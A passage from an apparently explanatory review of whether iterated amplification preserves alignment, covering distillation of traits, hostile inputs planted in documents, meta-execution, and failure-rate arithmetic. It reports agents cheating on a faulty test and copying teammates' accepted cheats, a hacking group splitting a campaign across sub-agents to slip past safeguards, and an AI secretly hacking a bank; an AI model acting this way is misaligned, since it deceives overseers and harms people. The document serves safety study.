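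Roe and colleagues conclude that limiting continual training may be an effective defence, and the frozen-teacher result fits with this. In both studies, the serious drift came when a model kept its changes and then produced its own next training signal. Iterated amplification could restart each round from the same base model and carry over only the data. The 2018 experiments did not do this, and it would take extra computation.

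The finding that traits rarely grow is less reassuring for the induction than for Roe and colleagues, who were worried about bad traits and would want them to fade. Iterated amplification needs a good trait, such as willingness to accept correction, to last through every round, so fading would be a failure. The 20-cycle result is encouraging, but it depended on having enough data. It also implies that an early flaw may still be there 20 rounds later.

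Unlike in amplification, each model in their loop answered alone, with no overseer or copies to consult, so the teacher was never better than the student. Amplification has the same H in every round, who could restore a faded trait, provided the loss shows in the answers H sees. The traits they tested were also ones a judge could recognise in a single reply. A disposition that matters only when the model and its overseer disagree would be harder to score, and might leave less evidence in the training data for the next model to learn from.

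### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from its teacher that its training answers do not show. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the standard demonstration. A teacher model is instructed to love owls and writes only sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to owls. A student trained on the numbers then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or chains of reasoning.

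The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. This matters for iterated amplification because Xₙ₊₁ learns from a system made up largely of copies of Xₙ, which is normally its direct ancestor.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through steering vectors. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these can shift the model's behaviour, for instance towards talking about owls. They found that the instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like such a vector. The instruction also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to reproduce those changes acquires nearly the same vector, and with it the fondness for owls. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they undid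 the corresponding change in the trained student, more than half of its owl-related behaviour disappeared.

This explains why the teacher and student need to share a starting model. What a steering vector does depends partly on the model, so the traces it leaves in a string of numbers have little effect on a model with different internal representations. The same explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, students generally picked up a preference for the same ones that a steering vector could make the untrained model prefer. Neither steering nor distillation produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

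Good traits could transfer the same way. If a disposition to keep the overseer informed behaved like a steering vector inside Xₙ, a student trained on Xₙ's cost estimates might inherit some of it, even though the estimates contain nothing about overseers. The student might then share some of Xₙ's aims as well as match its answers. But nobody seems to have checked whether corrigibility has such a simple form, and Blank and colleagues found that instructions which a steering vector approximates poorly do not transfer at all. A disposition to defer in some situations and object in others seems a poor candidate for transfer.

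There is also good reason to doubt that subliminal learning is common. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to a particular way of training. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

B and A are thin matrices, the rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets the correction's size. Nief and colleagues found that the effect is strongest at intermediate ranks, weak or absent at very low and very high ones, and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found the effect only under low-rank training.

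The transfer of a teacher's traits also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, under its default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of answers with that prompt and about 13 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 9 per cent for a model without this training. A student trained with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of answers under that prompt and 1 per cent under Qwen's default prompt.

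Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an unstable channel, which seems right for preferences for owls and wolves. A developer could not rely on it to pass on good traits, and could probably avoid passing on bad ones by training all the weights. But this instability is not a reason to dismiss the progressive misalignment that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, because they did train all the weights. Their case also differs because the teacher did not start with the unwanted trait.

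The studies of animal preferences differ greatly from amplification. In those studies, a researcher gives the teacher a trait, one distillation follows, and the training data are meaningless by design. An amplified system's answers have content, and H helps write them. If a person composes the final answer, it may carry fewer of the model's traces. Replacing H with H′ would probably weaken this protection in a system built on language models, because the cheapest way to make H′ is to fine-tune the same base model.

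Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used more realistic data. They made a model misaligned by training it on harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice, and used it as a teacher for a student that started from the same aligned model. The student saw only benign prompts. They compared three forms of training:

- The student learned from answers that the teacher wrote, which is how distillation works in the 2018 experiments.
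- The student learned the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token in those answers.
- The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied only the likelihood of each token the student had chosen.

Misalignment passed to the student in all three cases, and more of it passed in the last two than in the first. In the third, the student never trains on any text the teacher wrote, so filtering that text could not have stopped the transfer. More generally, data that passes a safety screen can still misalign a model trained on it.

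Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's effect from the data's by keeping the teacher fixed and changing the prompts or having another model write the responses. The data determined how much misalignment the student acquired, and the teacher determined where it appeared. Misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task as the teacher's harmful training, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same subject, such as medicine. This is some evidence on Armstrong's question about range. Checking that X₂ behaves well when it summarises transit reports may provide little evidence about how it behaves when it recommends a design, even though both tasks concern transit.

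Their most hopeful finding for iterated amplification is that the effect works in reverse. Training a misaligned model with an aligned teacher restored its alignment, and the improvement spread widely across tasks and subjects. This is evidence for the third premise, which starts from an aligned teacher.

This evidence is limited, however. Askin and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, so it is unclear how much would carry over to full training. Each student was distilled once from a fixed teacher, but amplification repeats the step with a new teacher each time. A score for whether answers are safe, truthful and helpful cannot show what a model would do if its own interests conflicted with the overseer's wishes. The teacher was also a single model, whereas in amplification the copies' subanswers pass through H before reaching the training data. H could therefore recognise and block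 some bad traits, but not those that leave no visible sign in the subanswers.

### Passing on safety deliberately

Some researchers hope distillation can transfer a model's skills without its bad aims. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers training a much weaker model, which is probably not misaligned, to imitate the work of a powerful model that its developers suspect is seriously misaligned. The post rates distillation techniques as mildly to moderately promising. Iterated amplification instead relies on the aims being transferred along with the skills. Both hopes could be right in their own settings, since Redwood's weak model can come from a different lineage, while the student in amplification is descended from its teachers. But if distillation can leave bad aims behind, one should ask what stops it from leaving good ones behind too.

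In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to transfer safe behaviour through distillation. Developers usually add safety training after pretraining, and later fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken its effects. Models that learn from safety-oriented text throughout pretraining keep their safe behaviour better, but they are expensive to build and tend to be less capable. Shang and colleagues used one such model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM, as the teacher for ordinary models. The student wrote responses to prompts from the teacher's safety material, and the teacher scored each token.

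Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on school mathematics and measured how often attacks drew harmful answers from them. The average attack success rate rose by 5.00 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, against 11.58 for the same model with ordinary safety training alone. The student also averaged 48.20 per cent on three tests of general ability, against the teacher's 27.42, so it had not inherited the teacher's weaker general ability along with its safety. The method also worked for larger students from the Llama family, once the team had matched up the different ways the models divide text into tokens.

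This is the clearest evidence that distillation can pass on a safe disposition that holds up under further training, which is close to what the induction needs. It also shows that shared ancestry is not always necessary. Subliminal learning needs it because the training data are unrelated to the trait, whereas here the prompts were about safety and the teacher's judgement of each token conveyed the trait directly.

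The conditions were easier than those in iterated amplification, however. The teacher stayed frozen, there was only one transfer, and the teacher was weaker than many of its students, whereas in amplification it is stronger. The transferred property was robust refusal, and no overseer was involved. Shang and colleagues also found that the transfer depended on the student writing its own responses while the teacher corrected them. Distillation in iterated amplification ordinarily trains the student on finished answers from the amplified system instead. Finally, Shang and colleagues chose training prompts that gave the teacher constant opportunities to show how it handles dangerous requests. Ten thousand questions about transit costs would give the amplified system few chances to show how it behaves when the planner is mistaken or when telling the truth is inconvenient, so the student would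 have little evidence of that behavior to learn from.

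## Do hostile inputs spread through the tree?

Ten thousand ordinary questions about transit costs would also contain few texts written to mislead the reader. Such texts become more likely once people rely on the system, because a contractor who knows that a model reads the bids has a reason to include a passage that makes it report a low price. The second premise of the induction has to hold for these texts too, and splitting the question might confine the passage's effect or spread it.

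### Inherited weaknesses

Everyone's judgement fails on some inputs, such as threats, clever arguments and badly designed forms. Christiano argued in 2016 that a model trained to imitate people will share these weaknesses, because a good imitation of somebody who falls for a trick falls for it too. Training a model to win approval may be worse, since a strong search for answers the planner likes will tend to find answers that exploit the planner's weaknesses.

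His proposed remedy is security amplification. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, meaning that it fails to do even roughly what people want. He prefers this to measuring how often a random input is bad, because a bad input that nobody can find does little harm in practice. Reliability amplification, for example by voting among copies, gives little protection against a text that misleads every copy in the same way.

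Christiano wants each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If dₙ is the effort needed to find a bad input after n rounds, the goal is

dₙ₊₁ ≥ c·dₙ, with c > 1

so that the effort grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If c is 2, ten rounds make an attack about a thousand times harder. The formula is a simplification, since difficulty is not really a single number.

The scheme needs a starting system that is already fairly secure. If random inputs often break it, there is no security to amplify. Christiano thinks a careful person is secure enough, because other people cannot reliably exploit one. The scheme removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. Distillation can add others, which he says developers would have to deal with separately.

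Wei Dai doubted that anyone could achieve this kind of robustness. Christiano said that he would be satisfied with security against attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. Dai replied that he did not see how this made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove it secure, but he thought it would be very hard to formally define such a limit on the attacker and use it in the proof. The other is to find the holes before an attacker does, which fails if the attacker is even slightly smarter than the defenders. Christiano acknowledged that he had no solution, only a plausible approach that people could either make work or find unworkable.

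### Meta-execution

In ordinary amplification, H reads the whole question, but in this approach, called meta-execution, no single copy does. The basic unit is a message, a piece of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to other copies. A copy sees the text of a few messages and the pointers in them, but it sees what a pointer refers to only if it opens it. It can also start a new copy, send a message to another copy or return a reply. Viewing an object or sending a message uses up part of a copy's fixed budget, and a copy must give some of its budget to any copy it consults.

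A contractor's bid would reach the first copy as something like "the bid with sections [1], [2] and [3]". That copy could ask another whether the price in [2] is higher than the price in a rival bid, and use the answer without reading either document. The contractor controls the raw text, but most copies see only messages that other copies wrote, and those copies try not to mislead the next reader. Christiano hopes an attacker would have to do extra work to overcome the copies' influence. He tried the idea on three kinds of weakness.

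The first is a magic phrase, such as "not playing solitaire", that makes the agent fail whenever it sees it. In meta-execution, one copy sees only "not", another sees only "playing", and others build up the meaning from their reports, so a single copy may never read the whole phrase. The copies don't know which phrase is dangerous, but they can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force a particular unusual phrase into a message. This doesn't help if the dangerous phrase is a common one, such as "one more". Christiano accepts that, because an agent with such a weakness was not secure enough to start with.

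Splitting up the words does not protect against an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano would have the copies judge it in the abstract. They would ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], then check whether the record of those judgements justifies being convinced. If it doesn't, the system has caught the problem. If one of the steps was misleading, splitting it further might expose that.

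However, an argument might convince H, still convince H when H looks at an abstract record of how it did so, still convince H when H looks at a record of that, and so on. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If one exists, attacking the system can never become harder than finding that argument, no matter how many rounds are run. He struggled to construct a plausible example, and he was unsure whether to call such an argument unreasonable, because a person who examined it at every level would endorse it. But that endorsement gives limited reassurance, because copies of the same H judge every level. If H has a blind spot about, say, very large numbers, it could appear at all of them.

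The third weakness is a faulty intuition, a snap judgement that a person cannot break down any further. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally. The system can ask the question in many slightly different ways, look for reasons to distrust the intuition here, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. These precautions work against intuitions that fail on a particular wording, but do much less if the intuition is wrong across all similar cases.

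Christiano called his discussion of these cases vague and said he could not argue convincingly that meta-execution would handle any of them. He thought people could learn something by acting as the copies themselves. He also expected that, even if the method worked, it would be hard to tell whether it improved security. In a note added later, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution cannot work on its own.

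### Corrupted answers and extra entrances

Splitting a task can also hide an attack and spread its effects. Suppose the copy that reads the contractor's bid falls for the hidden passage and reports that maintenance will cost four million a year. The planner receives this as an ordinary subanswer and never sees the passage, so they are less likely to notice the trick than if they had read the bid themselves. They may also repeat the figure in the next subquestion, sending it down another branch of the tree. If the final answer then enters the training data, the next model learns from it.

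A hostile input could do worse than introduce a wrong number. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) describes the fear that a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail could turn a copy against the system, so that it tries to corrupt others. The more copies work on a problem, the greater the chance that one goes wrong, whether by accident or because an adversary planted something. Even without an adversary, a copy searching through a huge number of possible plans or proofs could come across a text that misleads it. One commenter compared splitting tasks to programming, where it is easy to make mistakes, and worried that meta-execution would add its own flaws.

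A rough calculation shows when the tree contains an attack and when it spreads it. Suppose each copy asks b subquestions, the leaves are D levels below the root, and a corrupted answer corrupts the copy that receives it with probability q. If only one leaf reads the hostile text, its effect reaches the root with probability at most qᴰ, which falls with every extra level. But if every leaf has some chance p of going wrong by itself, the expected number of corruptions that reach the root is

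p·(b·q)ᴰ

which grows with depth whenever b·q is more than 1. The planner asks three questions at each level, so deeper trees are safer only if a corrupted answer gets past the planner less than a third of the time. With ten questions per level, the limit is a tenth. The calculation assumes that corruptions occur independently, which is generous, because copies of one model tend to fall for the same things.

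Splitting therefore helps most against an attacker who can place text in only one document, and least against one whose text reaches many leaves. The important quantity in both cases is q, the chance that H accepts a corrupted subanswer, which nobody has measured for an amplified system.

### What a limited view costs

Christiano's later proposal tries to reduce that chance by limiting what each overseer can read. Saunders distinguishes a high-bandwidth overseer, who reads as much of the input as they can in fifteen minutes to a day, from a low-bandwidth overseer, who can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases.

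A small set of messages is attractive because developers could check all of it. At ten seconds per message, reading 10⁸ messages would take one person roughly 140 years of full-time work, which is within reach of a large team, but no team could read 10³⁰. Saunders points out that if an overseer can see only a fixed list of messages, developers could write down the response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a great many copies of a lookup table could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

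Dai's main objection concerns knowledge that people have but cannot explain. A translator's sense of the language works only on whole sentences, so the translator can't use it when the text arrives one word at a time. Dai argued that being corrigible is similar. To help a user while keeping them in control, a person forms a picture of what the user wants, interprets the request in light of it, and weighs several considerations, mostly without being able to say how. An overseer who sees two words at a time would read too literally and miss ambiguities without knowing it.

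Christiano conceded that the system would lose some abilities. He proposed that it recover them from outside sources, such as texts and human translators, and learn a policy for using those sources safely. Dai replied that the same problem would recur with those sources. If the system learns from people in large pieces, it risks corrupting them or learning from people who are already corrupted, and if it learns in small pieces, it again misses what they cannot put into words.

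Dai and Christiano had been using "corrigible" differently. Dai imagined a user who asks an AI to make money, and an AI that secretly hacks a bank because it does not know that the user would object. Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the theft because it expected the user to correct it. He did not expect small pieces to understand people well from the start, but he hoped that they would never work against correction and that understanding would grow as amplification went on. Dai then said that he had seriously misunderstood the term, and asked whether anything short of building such a system could settle the matter.

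This reply defends the safety claim by narrowing it. An assistant that means well but does not know that its user minds theft is aligned in Christiano's sense, though few people would want to use it. The city planner would also want to know how many such mistakes to expect, which Christiano's definition does not cover.

Christiano had some evidence that small pieces can be enough for a task that people do at a glance. He played three rounds of a game in which two players argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, the other disputes the ears, and the argument narrows until the judge looks at a single pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily and that amplification could therefore classify images. A commenter replied that this works only when people can describe the difference. Most people can tell apart two friends who look alike, but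 few could say which features they rely on.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky raises a different objection to the limited view. He recalls asking Christiano what a large system of small aligned agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky argues that if no agent understands which actions have which consequences, the most obvious way for the agents' alignment to carry over to the whole system is gone. One reply was that aligning the pieces ensures only that none of them sabotages the result, and that the rest has to come from people working out in advance how the pieces should act. Christiano agreed that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, and said there is no automatic reason for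 amplification to preserve alignment.

Recent incidents suggest that this is a practical concern. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes a hacking group that got around safeguards by dividing its campaign among several sub-agents. A safeguard that judges each request separately can fail when every request looks harmless. Giving each copy a narrow view may therefore protect it from being misled but also hide the purpose of its work. Anderson concludes that the safety properties of individual agents often do not carry over to groups. The hacking case differs from amplification in that a well-meaning H divides the work in amplification.

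Some people who discussed Saunders's post hoped to combine the two kinds of oversight. A tree of high-bandwidth overseers, small enough that corruption would be unlikely, would design the rules for a larger tree of low-bandwidth overseers. But if the small tree were corrupted anyway, it could hide the harmful input in the rules, where it might corrupt the people checking them.

### How far bad behaviour spreads among AI agents

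No published experiment compares how hard it is to mislead one copy of a model with how hard it is to mislead an amplified system of copies, so security amplification remains untested. The closest evidence comes from 2026 studies of language models that work in groups and read each other's messages.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that make an agent pass them on. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one started with such an idea. When that agent could write to all the others, harmful ideas spread in some models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted a message about AI supremacy. When it could write to only one agent, which then had to pass the idea on, adoption was low, and the idea usually didn't survive two steps.

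In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, keeping only their files. If an agent passes an idea on with probability p at each meeting, the idea spreads exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others, which is the same kind of threshold as in the tree. Some ideas kept their content for ten steps, while others spread just as well even as their content faded. A defence that searches subanswers for the original text may therefore miss a hostile input that has changed over several levels.

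The most effective defence was a brief warning in each agent's standing instructions, which made the agents almost completely immune. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible than busy ones, and harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. These results are encouraging for amplification, because every copy has a definite question to answer and H's instructions could easily include a warning. But the warning described the kind of attack the researchers were testing, and security amplification is supposed to work against weaknesses that nobody has identified.

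The shape of the network also affects how far a false claim spreads. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured how many other agents each misled agent goes on to mislead, on average. Above 1, a false claim tends to spread, and below 1 it tends to die out. Under attack and without a defence, the figure was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 when a few agents were hubs with many connections. Controlling how agents interacted brought it below 1 in every network tested, and helped more than changing how the agents were prompted to reason. In a tree, each copy answers only one parent, so corruption moving upward has no such hubs, but a corrupted overseer who writes ten subquestions acts as a hub for corruption moving downward.

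The largest of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report the problem instead. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of code their teammates had submitted. The table gives the main results, which are not exactly comparable because they come from several experiments.

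| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In networks of 256 agents, no neighbour that cheated | 2% |
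| In networks of 256 agents, at least one neighbour that cheated | 44% |

In the large networks, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent after one round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Cheating reached 34 per cent in networks with random links and 26 per cent in those where neighbours were mostly linked to each other, but the experiment had too little statistical power to establish that difference.

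Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In the networks, cheating was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them. In a smaller experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents who were warned still cheated, but 82 per cent did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

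Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and about a third of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. One suggestion for amplification is to have a second copy check the reasoning of every copy, which would roughly double the compute. Vaid's result suggests that much of the problem will remain if the check only adds a label. A tree could do better by discarding the rejected subanswer before H reads it, though Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected work from a shared record would stop the spread.

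Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Copying was especially tempting because the cheat passed a test that no honest solution could pass. A planner's assistant rarely has to choose between answering honestly and succeeding, but it might if training rewarded answers for winning the planner's approval, as Christiano and colleagues expect many applications to do.

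### From a network to a tree with distillation

The agents in these studies can influence each other in more ways than the copies in a tree, because they read the same record, send messages to their teammates and carry on for several rounds. The star network in *From Spark to Fire* (2026) is the closest to a tree in shape, with one central agent exchanging messages with four others, but its agents keep talking for five rounds. In basic amplification, a copy answers one question and stops, and copies working on different subquestions see each other's answers only if H passes them on. Both limits should slow any spread. A human H might also notice a suspicious subanswer that a model would accept, although in practice H′ takes over most of that work.

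In other ways, a tree is more exposed. Its leaves are all copies of one model, so a text that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest, whereas a network of different models would include some that resist. The overseer, H, also has less reason to be suspicious than Vaid's agents, because H asked for the subanswers to use them, while the agents' instructions explicitly forbade the cheat.

The largest difference is that none of these studies included distillation, which would train a new model on what the agents produced. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat had less effect on later work once agents no longer remembered it. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32 per cent of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, hardly different from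 the 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Distillation has no such reset, because the next model is trained on whatever reaches the final answers. Every answer in the training set counts as correct, much like a cheat that the record marks as accepted. A few corrupted answers among ten thousand might have no effect, or the next model might learn from them that such answers are acceptable. Vaid calls it an important open problem whether an accepted cheat in a training set causes lasting misalignment.

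## Do errors compound over levels and rounds?

Copies of a model also give bad answers when nobody is trying to mislead them. One copy might misread a maintenance contract, and another might leave out a fact because the planner would not like it. Strictly, the induction allows no such failures, but a low rate might be tolerable if it stayed low. It therefore matters whether each round adds failures or removes them.

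### The arithmetic of failure

Let ε be the chance that one copy gives a bad answer. Suppose that H asks n subquestions, that the copies fail independently, and that a single bad subanswer is enough to spoil H's conclusion. The conclusion is sound only if all n subanswers are, so its failure rate is

ε′ = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ten subquestions and ε at 1 per cent, the amplified system fails 9.6 per cent of the time. If distillation reproduces that rate exactly, each copy in the next round also fails 9.6 per cent of the time, and the amplified system fails 63 per cent of the time. A round later it fails more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That last figure is the chance that at least one of a thousand leaves goes wrong, whether the thousand calls happen in one tree or over three rounds of training.

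One bad subanswer does not always spoil the result, because H may notice it. A planner who hears that a bus line will cost nine billion a year to maintain, for example, will ask again. But the threshold from the calculation for hostile inputs applies here too, so with ten subquestions H has to catch nine out of ten bad subanswers to keep the failure rate from rising. That may be feasible when the errors are absurd numbers, but it is much harder when a plausible summary omits something.

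The usual remedy is redundancy. H can put each subquestion to three copies and take the majority answer, which is bad only if at least two copies fail:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

In the worst case, copies that fail also agree with each other. Even then, voting cuts a 1 per cent failure rate to 0.03 per cent, and combining ten such answers raises it only to 0.3 per cent, so the next round starts with a lower failure rate than the last. If copies fail 5 per cent of the time, voting cuts the rate to 0.7 per cent, but combining ten answers raises it to 7 per cent, above where it started.

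The break-even point for ten subquestions is about 3.5 per cent. For n subquestions and small ε, the combined rate is roughly 3nε², so the break-even point is near 1/(3n). An overseer who asks a hundred subquestions needs copies that fail less than about a third of 1 per cent of the time. The city planner, who asks three, can tolerate a failure rate of almost 13 per cent.

Where the vote takes place also matters. If H lets the copies answer without voting and then takes a majority among three finished answers, a 1 per cent error rate rises to 9.6 per cent in each finished answer, and the vote lowers it to 2.6 per cent, still above the starting rate. Voting on subquestions takes thirty calls instead of ten.

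All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose that on a share s of subquestions every copy fails together, and that on the rest they fail separately at rate ε. With ten subquestions and three votes on each,

ε′ = 1 − [(1 − s)(1 − 3ε² + 2ε³)]¹⁰

If s is only 0.2 per cent, the shared failures alone spoil 2 per cent of H's conclusions, twice the failure rate that voting was meant to reduce. The table shows the four cases, with ten subquestions per round.

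| Round | No voting, starting at 1% | Voting, starting at 1% | Voting, starting at 5% | Voting, starting at 1%, with 0.2% shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 13% | 3.5% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 39% | 5.4% |

For small rates, the formula is approximately ε′ = 10s + 30ε². The failure rate can settle only if ε = 10s + 30ε² has a solution, which requires s to be at most 1/1,200, or about 0.08 per cent. If s is higher, the failure rate grows every round, however reliable the copies were at the start.

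More voters would remove nearly all the separate failures but none of the shared ones. The failure rate would then stay at 2 per cent if the copies in the next round still shared failures on only 0.2 per cent of questions. This is doubtful, because all of those copies will have trained on the same spoiled answers. If the whole 2 per cent became shared, the failure rate would rise to 18 per cent in the next round and 87 per cent in the one after.

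### Christiano's proposal for removing errors

Reliability amplification, which Christiano proposed in 2016, is a more elaborate form of voting. He modelled each copy as aligned with probability 1 − ε and actively working against its user with probability ε. The aim is to combine several copies into a group that goes wrong with probability less than ε.

In his scheme, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an action. Each copy then marks the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among the most approved. If all three copies are aligned, the chosen action is aligned too. The probability of two bad copies is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The probability of one bad copy is about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, so the overall chance of a bad action would still be about ε. The scheme therefore helps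 to the extent that the two aligned copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance. Because the procedure can be repeated, even a slight advantage could be enough.

Ordinary redundant computing relies on all working machines giving the same right answer. But a question such as "How should we phase the construction?" has many acceptable answers. Christiano gives the example of a model that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers cannot agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, and the failure rate cannot fall below 1 per cent. The copies therefore need to be able to negotiate a common answer.

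This is harder for a series of decisions. If the group adopts one copy's first step, the later steps may depend on a plan only that copy has worked out, and the other two cannot take over if that copy is the bad one. Christiano's solution is for the copies to write a shared set of notes that any of them could continue from, and he recognised that this assumes they can do so.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that is no cleverer than the others has a limited ability to mislead them, but a much cleverer one could persuade them to do something that fails in a way too subtle for them to foresee. The scheme would then raise the failure rate, since three copies are about three times as likely as one to include a bad copy.

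Finally, discussion uses up time that a copy could have spent on the question, so the group loses some capability. Suppose one use of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and costs an amount Δ of capability, while one use of ordinary amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and gains Δ′. A mixture of the two can improve both reliability and capability only if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

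In the example with ten subquestions, R′ is about 10. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a three-way vote divides the rate by about 34, so each round of amplification has to gain at least two thirds as much capability as a vote loses. At 3 per cent, the vote divides the rate by only 11, so the gain has to nearly equal the loss. Christiano thought it quite plausible but not certain that the condition could be met. He added that if reliability amplification worked badly, cascading failures could be fatal to the plan of building a strong aligned system out of weak ones.

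One commenter pointed out that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If each copy fails on a particular question 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three fails 65 per cent of the time, and a large vote almost always fails. Christiano's plan leaves such questions to security amplification. The commenter also wondered why corrigibility would fail at random, since a disposition to resist correction seems more likely to appear in response to particular inputs. This objection is stronger for today's models than for Christiano's abstract one. All copies of a language model have the same weights, and their answers differ only because words are chosen at random. A tendency to hide mistakes from the planner would be in those weights, so every copy would have it.

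### How training can remove random errors

Distillation can itself act as a kind of vote. Suppose the planner and the copies answer one type of cost question a thousand times, get it right 930 times, and make 70 scattered mistakes. X minimizes the usual training objective by giving each answer the same probability as its teacher does, so an ideal student gives the right answer a probability of 93 per cent. If X samples its answers from these probabilities, it will make mistakes as often as its teacher, but if it always gives the most probable answer, it will make none, because each particular mistake is less probable than the right answer.

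Scattered mistakes are also hard to learn because nothing in the question predicts them. A model with limited capacity may therefore learn the rule and ignore the exceptions.

Distillation can make systematic mistakes worse. If the amplified system always omits the cost of extra security staff on night buses, the wrong total is the most probable answer to any question involving night buses, and X will learn to give it every time. The same happens if the teacher makes that mistake only 60 per cent of the time, because the wrong answer is still the most probable one. A frequent error can then become a certain one, shared by every copy in the next round. Another commenter on Christiano's work called this problem hidden error amplification. Reliability amplification removes errors that an aligned copy can detect, but an undetected error reappears in various forms in thousands of copies of the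 next model. The loss of refusals that Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed may have been a drift of this kind.

Whether iterated amplification needs an explicit vote is therefore an empirical question. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher funded by Christiano, tried to answer it with his Farlamp project, short for "failures in RL-based amplification". RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high reward. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Möhn planned to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail on purpose, and measure how the overall failure rate changed. Christiano had suggested that reinforcement learning already contains some reliability amplification. If the overseer misjudges an answer 1 per cent of the time, the average reward changes by only about 0.01, so training still discourages very bad actions.

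Möhn later decided to put the failures into the original supervised version first. His first experiment used a tiny model on easy tasks, with little data and short training runs on a local machine. The encouraging result was that the distilled model, averaged over its recent versions, became more reliable than the amplified system teaching it. He said the other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his own mistakes, which he thought it was better to find before running more expensive experiments.

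The 2018 experiments found the opposite, with X always less accurate than its teacher. The two findings are probably compatible. Christiano and colleagues used an overseer that never made a mistake, so their amplified system went wrong mainly where X had not yet learned the answers. If Möhn's added failures were random, training could have averaged them out.

Möhn's project, which ran from June 2019 to February 2020 (Möhn 2020, *I'm leaving AI alignment*), is the only published attempt that a search found to measure how an overseer's failures pass through the amplification loop. The search found no later results, even for the version with reinforcement learning. One encouraging result on easy tasks shows that a student can be more reliable than its teacher, but not for which kinds of failure this holds or whether the advantage lasts over several rounds on harder tasks.

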